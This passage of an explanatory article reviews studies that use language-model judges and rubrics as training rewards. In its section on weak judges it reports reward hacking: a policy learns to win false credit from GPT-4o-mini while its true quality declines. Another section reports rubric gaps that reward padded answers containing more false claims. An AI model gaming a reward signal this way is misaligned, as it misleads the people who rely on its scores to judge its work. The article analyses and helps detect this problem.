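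#### Judges that compare pairs

Liu and colleagues also trained judges that compare two responses. To turn their verdicts into a reward for GRPO, they used each response's share of wins against the others in its group:

```
reward = number of other responses it beats / (group size - 1)
```

A response that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 0.71. The judge has to compare every pair in the group, so training took roughly six times as long as it did when each response was scored separately.

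After training, the reasoning judge matched the gold standard's choice in 94.8% of pairs and the non-reasoning judge in 90.0%. The policies followed the same pattern as before. The policy trained with the reasoning judge is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In Arena Hard, it scored 90.8 on creative writing and 86.2 on hard prompts, close to the 92.4 and 86.8 of OpenAI's o3, but the same doubt applies to the policy's scores.

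### Rubric scores from a fixed judge

Developers can use a general language model as the judge without training it. They give it a rubric for each prompt and use its scores as the reward to train the policy. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues did this in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) for medicine and science, with about 20,000 questions in each. GPT-4o and o3-mini used reference answers to write the rubrics, which averaged seven or eight criteria. GPT-4o-mini then scored 16 responses per question from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy.

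In the most successful version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10. The policy trained this way scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond than a policy whose judge gave a score from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Both figures are relative, so a rise from 20 to 26.2 would count as 31%.

The advantage was much smaller against a judge that had a reference answer but no rubric. A separate experiment helps explain why. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

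| What the judge received in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Response only | 23.9 |
| Reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric by a model without the reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric by a model with the reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric by people | 34.8 |

The paper reports that even the weakest rubric method significantly outperforms scoring with a reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points. Scoring with the reference answer alone achieves about two thirds of the 12-point gain from the best rubrics. Turning the answer into criteria adds another 4.2 points, so the rubric itself seems to contribute something.

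Another weakness of the HealthBench results is that GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the policies on the benchmark, so a policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's errors would keep that advantage in the final test. Physicians wrote the rubrics for that test, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more trustworthy because that benchmark has an answer key.

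#### When the judge is weak

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) later tested how reliable GPT-4o-mini is as a judge during training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Like Gunjal and colleagues, they work at Scale AI and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on medical and scientific questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and others used GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but had no influence on training.

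Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit:

```
exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject
                    / weight of all new credits
```

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the policy's apparent improvement was false credit. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, most often giving credit for a criterion with two requirements when the response met only one.

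On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended, at 0.316. GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising, so they did not reveal its policy's decline.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no other judge. They had the policy answer questions with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated the probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. As the policy learns to meet the criteria in rubrics, the two probabilities should move closer together. In all four main runs, this measure correlated closely with the panel's scores (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of when they did.

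#### When the rubric leaves things out

A better judge can't fix a rubric that omits something important. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics. Without them, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

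The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight was on things a response should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was on things it should avoid or get right. A policy could score higher by adding material, and the responses became longer and contained more false claims. Effective penalties may be hard to write into a rubric. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' tests, removing the criteria for common mistakes left the policy's HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2. They suggest that language models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

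The panel also consists of language models. Its members agreed with human graders on individual criteria about as well as human graders agree with one another, but that agreement doesn't validate their overall preference for the original model. The team also trained only once per setting. Still, the same panel reversed its preference when it judged without the rubric, which is hard to explain unless the rubrics left out much of the criteria the panel otherwise applied.

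#### Transfer to other tests

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory looked at whether training against a judge brings benefits beyond higher scores from that judge. They used GPT-OSS-120B to write questions from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents, pairing each question with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 criteria. The model being trained, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, answered the questions without the passage, while the judge, GPT-OSS-20B, was given both the passage and the rubric.

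One of their arguments for rubrics is that judging several criteria reduces noise. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, then

```
variance of total score    = variance per criterion / effective number of criteria

effective number           = (sum of weights)^2 / (sum of squared weights)
```

Four criteria with equal weights have an effective number of four. With weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, the effective number is only 100/36, or about 2.8, because one criterion dominates. Errors the judge makes on every criterion don't average out, as Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge, and these are the errors a policy can learn to exploit.

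On held-out questions, the judge gave the original model 26.1% of the available points, a version that had learned by imitating answers 41.8%, and the GRPO policy 71.7%. Since the same judge provided the rewards, these scores can't rule out hacking. Four tests with answer keys are better evidence:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 84.5 | 85.4 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 50.1 | 52.9 |
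| GPQA Main (science) | 25.2 | 33.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 24.2 | 32.3 |

The policy therefore learned something beyond how to get high scores from the judge. The gain on GSM8K is small enough to be chance. The science gains are larger, but GPQA-Diamond is a subset of GPQA Main, so the two results aren't independent. The original model also did no better than guessing on these four-option questions, and part of the improvement could come from giving answers in the expected format.

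It's also unclear how much the rubrics contributed. Bhattarai and colleagues didn't train a policy on single scores from the same judge, and they tested the imitation-trained version only on the held-out questions. The results come from one training run.

### Preference training with R3

Anugraha and colleagues also used R3 to train a policy by DPO. DPO learns from response pairs that are fixed before training, so the policy can't search for responses that the judge overrates. The policy can still learn a consistent bias in the judge's choices, such as a preference for long answers.

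The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the prompts came from HelpSteer3. GPT-4.1 mini graded the results on MT-Bench and WildBench, two sets of open-ended requests:

| Judge that chose between responses | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5.75 | 15.70 |
| RM-R1, 14B | 5.98 | 20.42 |
| RM-R1, 32B | 6.01 | 22.28 |
| Nemotron, 49B | 6.38 | 22.83 |
| Nemotron multilingual, 49B | 6.20 | 23.30 |
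| R3, 4B | 5.95 | 22.00 |
| R3, 8B | 6.13 | 21.67 |
| R3, 14B | 6.20 | 23.45 |

All the judges improved the policy. The 14-billion-parameter R3 model did clearly better than the RM-R1 model of the same size on WildBench. Its lead of 0.15 over a judge more than three times as large is too small to mean much, especially as the 4-billion R3 model beat the 8-billion R3 model by twice that margin.

Anugraha and colleagues also tried GRPO with R3's scores as the reward, and report that DPO was generally stronger and more stable. They suspect that R3's scores are not calibrated well enough for GRPO, which depends on the size of the differences between scores. The results with the 14-billion-parameter judge fit this account, as the policy reached at most 19.32 on WildBench. With the 8-billion-parameter judge and 16 samples per prompt, however, GRPO reached 22.68, higher than DPO's 21.67. The starting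 policy scored 12.66 in the GRPO experiments and 15.70 in the DPO ones, so the results may not be comparable. DPO was clearly faster, taking about 4 hours, compared with about 88 hours for the 16-sample GRPO run on the same four processors.

All these scores depend on GPT-4.1 mini, which also helped make R3's training data. R3 may have learned some of GPT-4.1 mini's preferences from that data, which would give policies trained with R3 an advantage when GPT-4.1 mini grades them.
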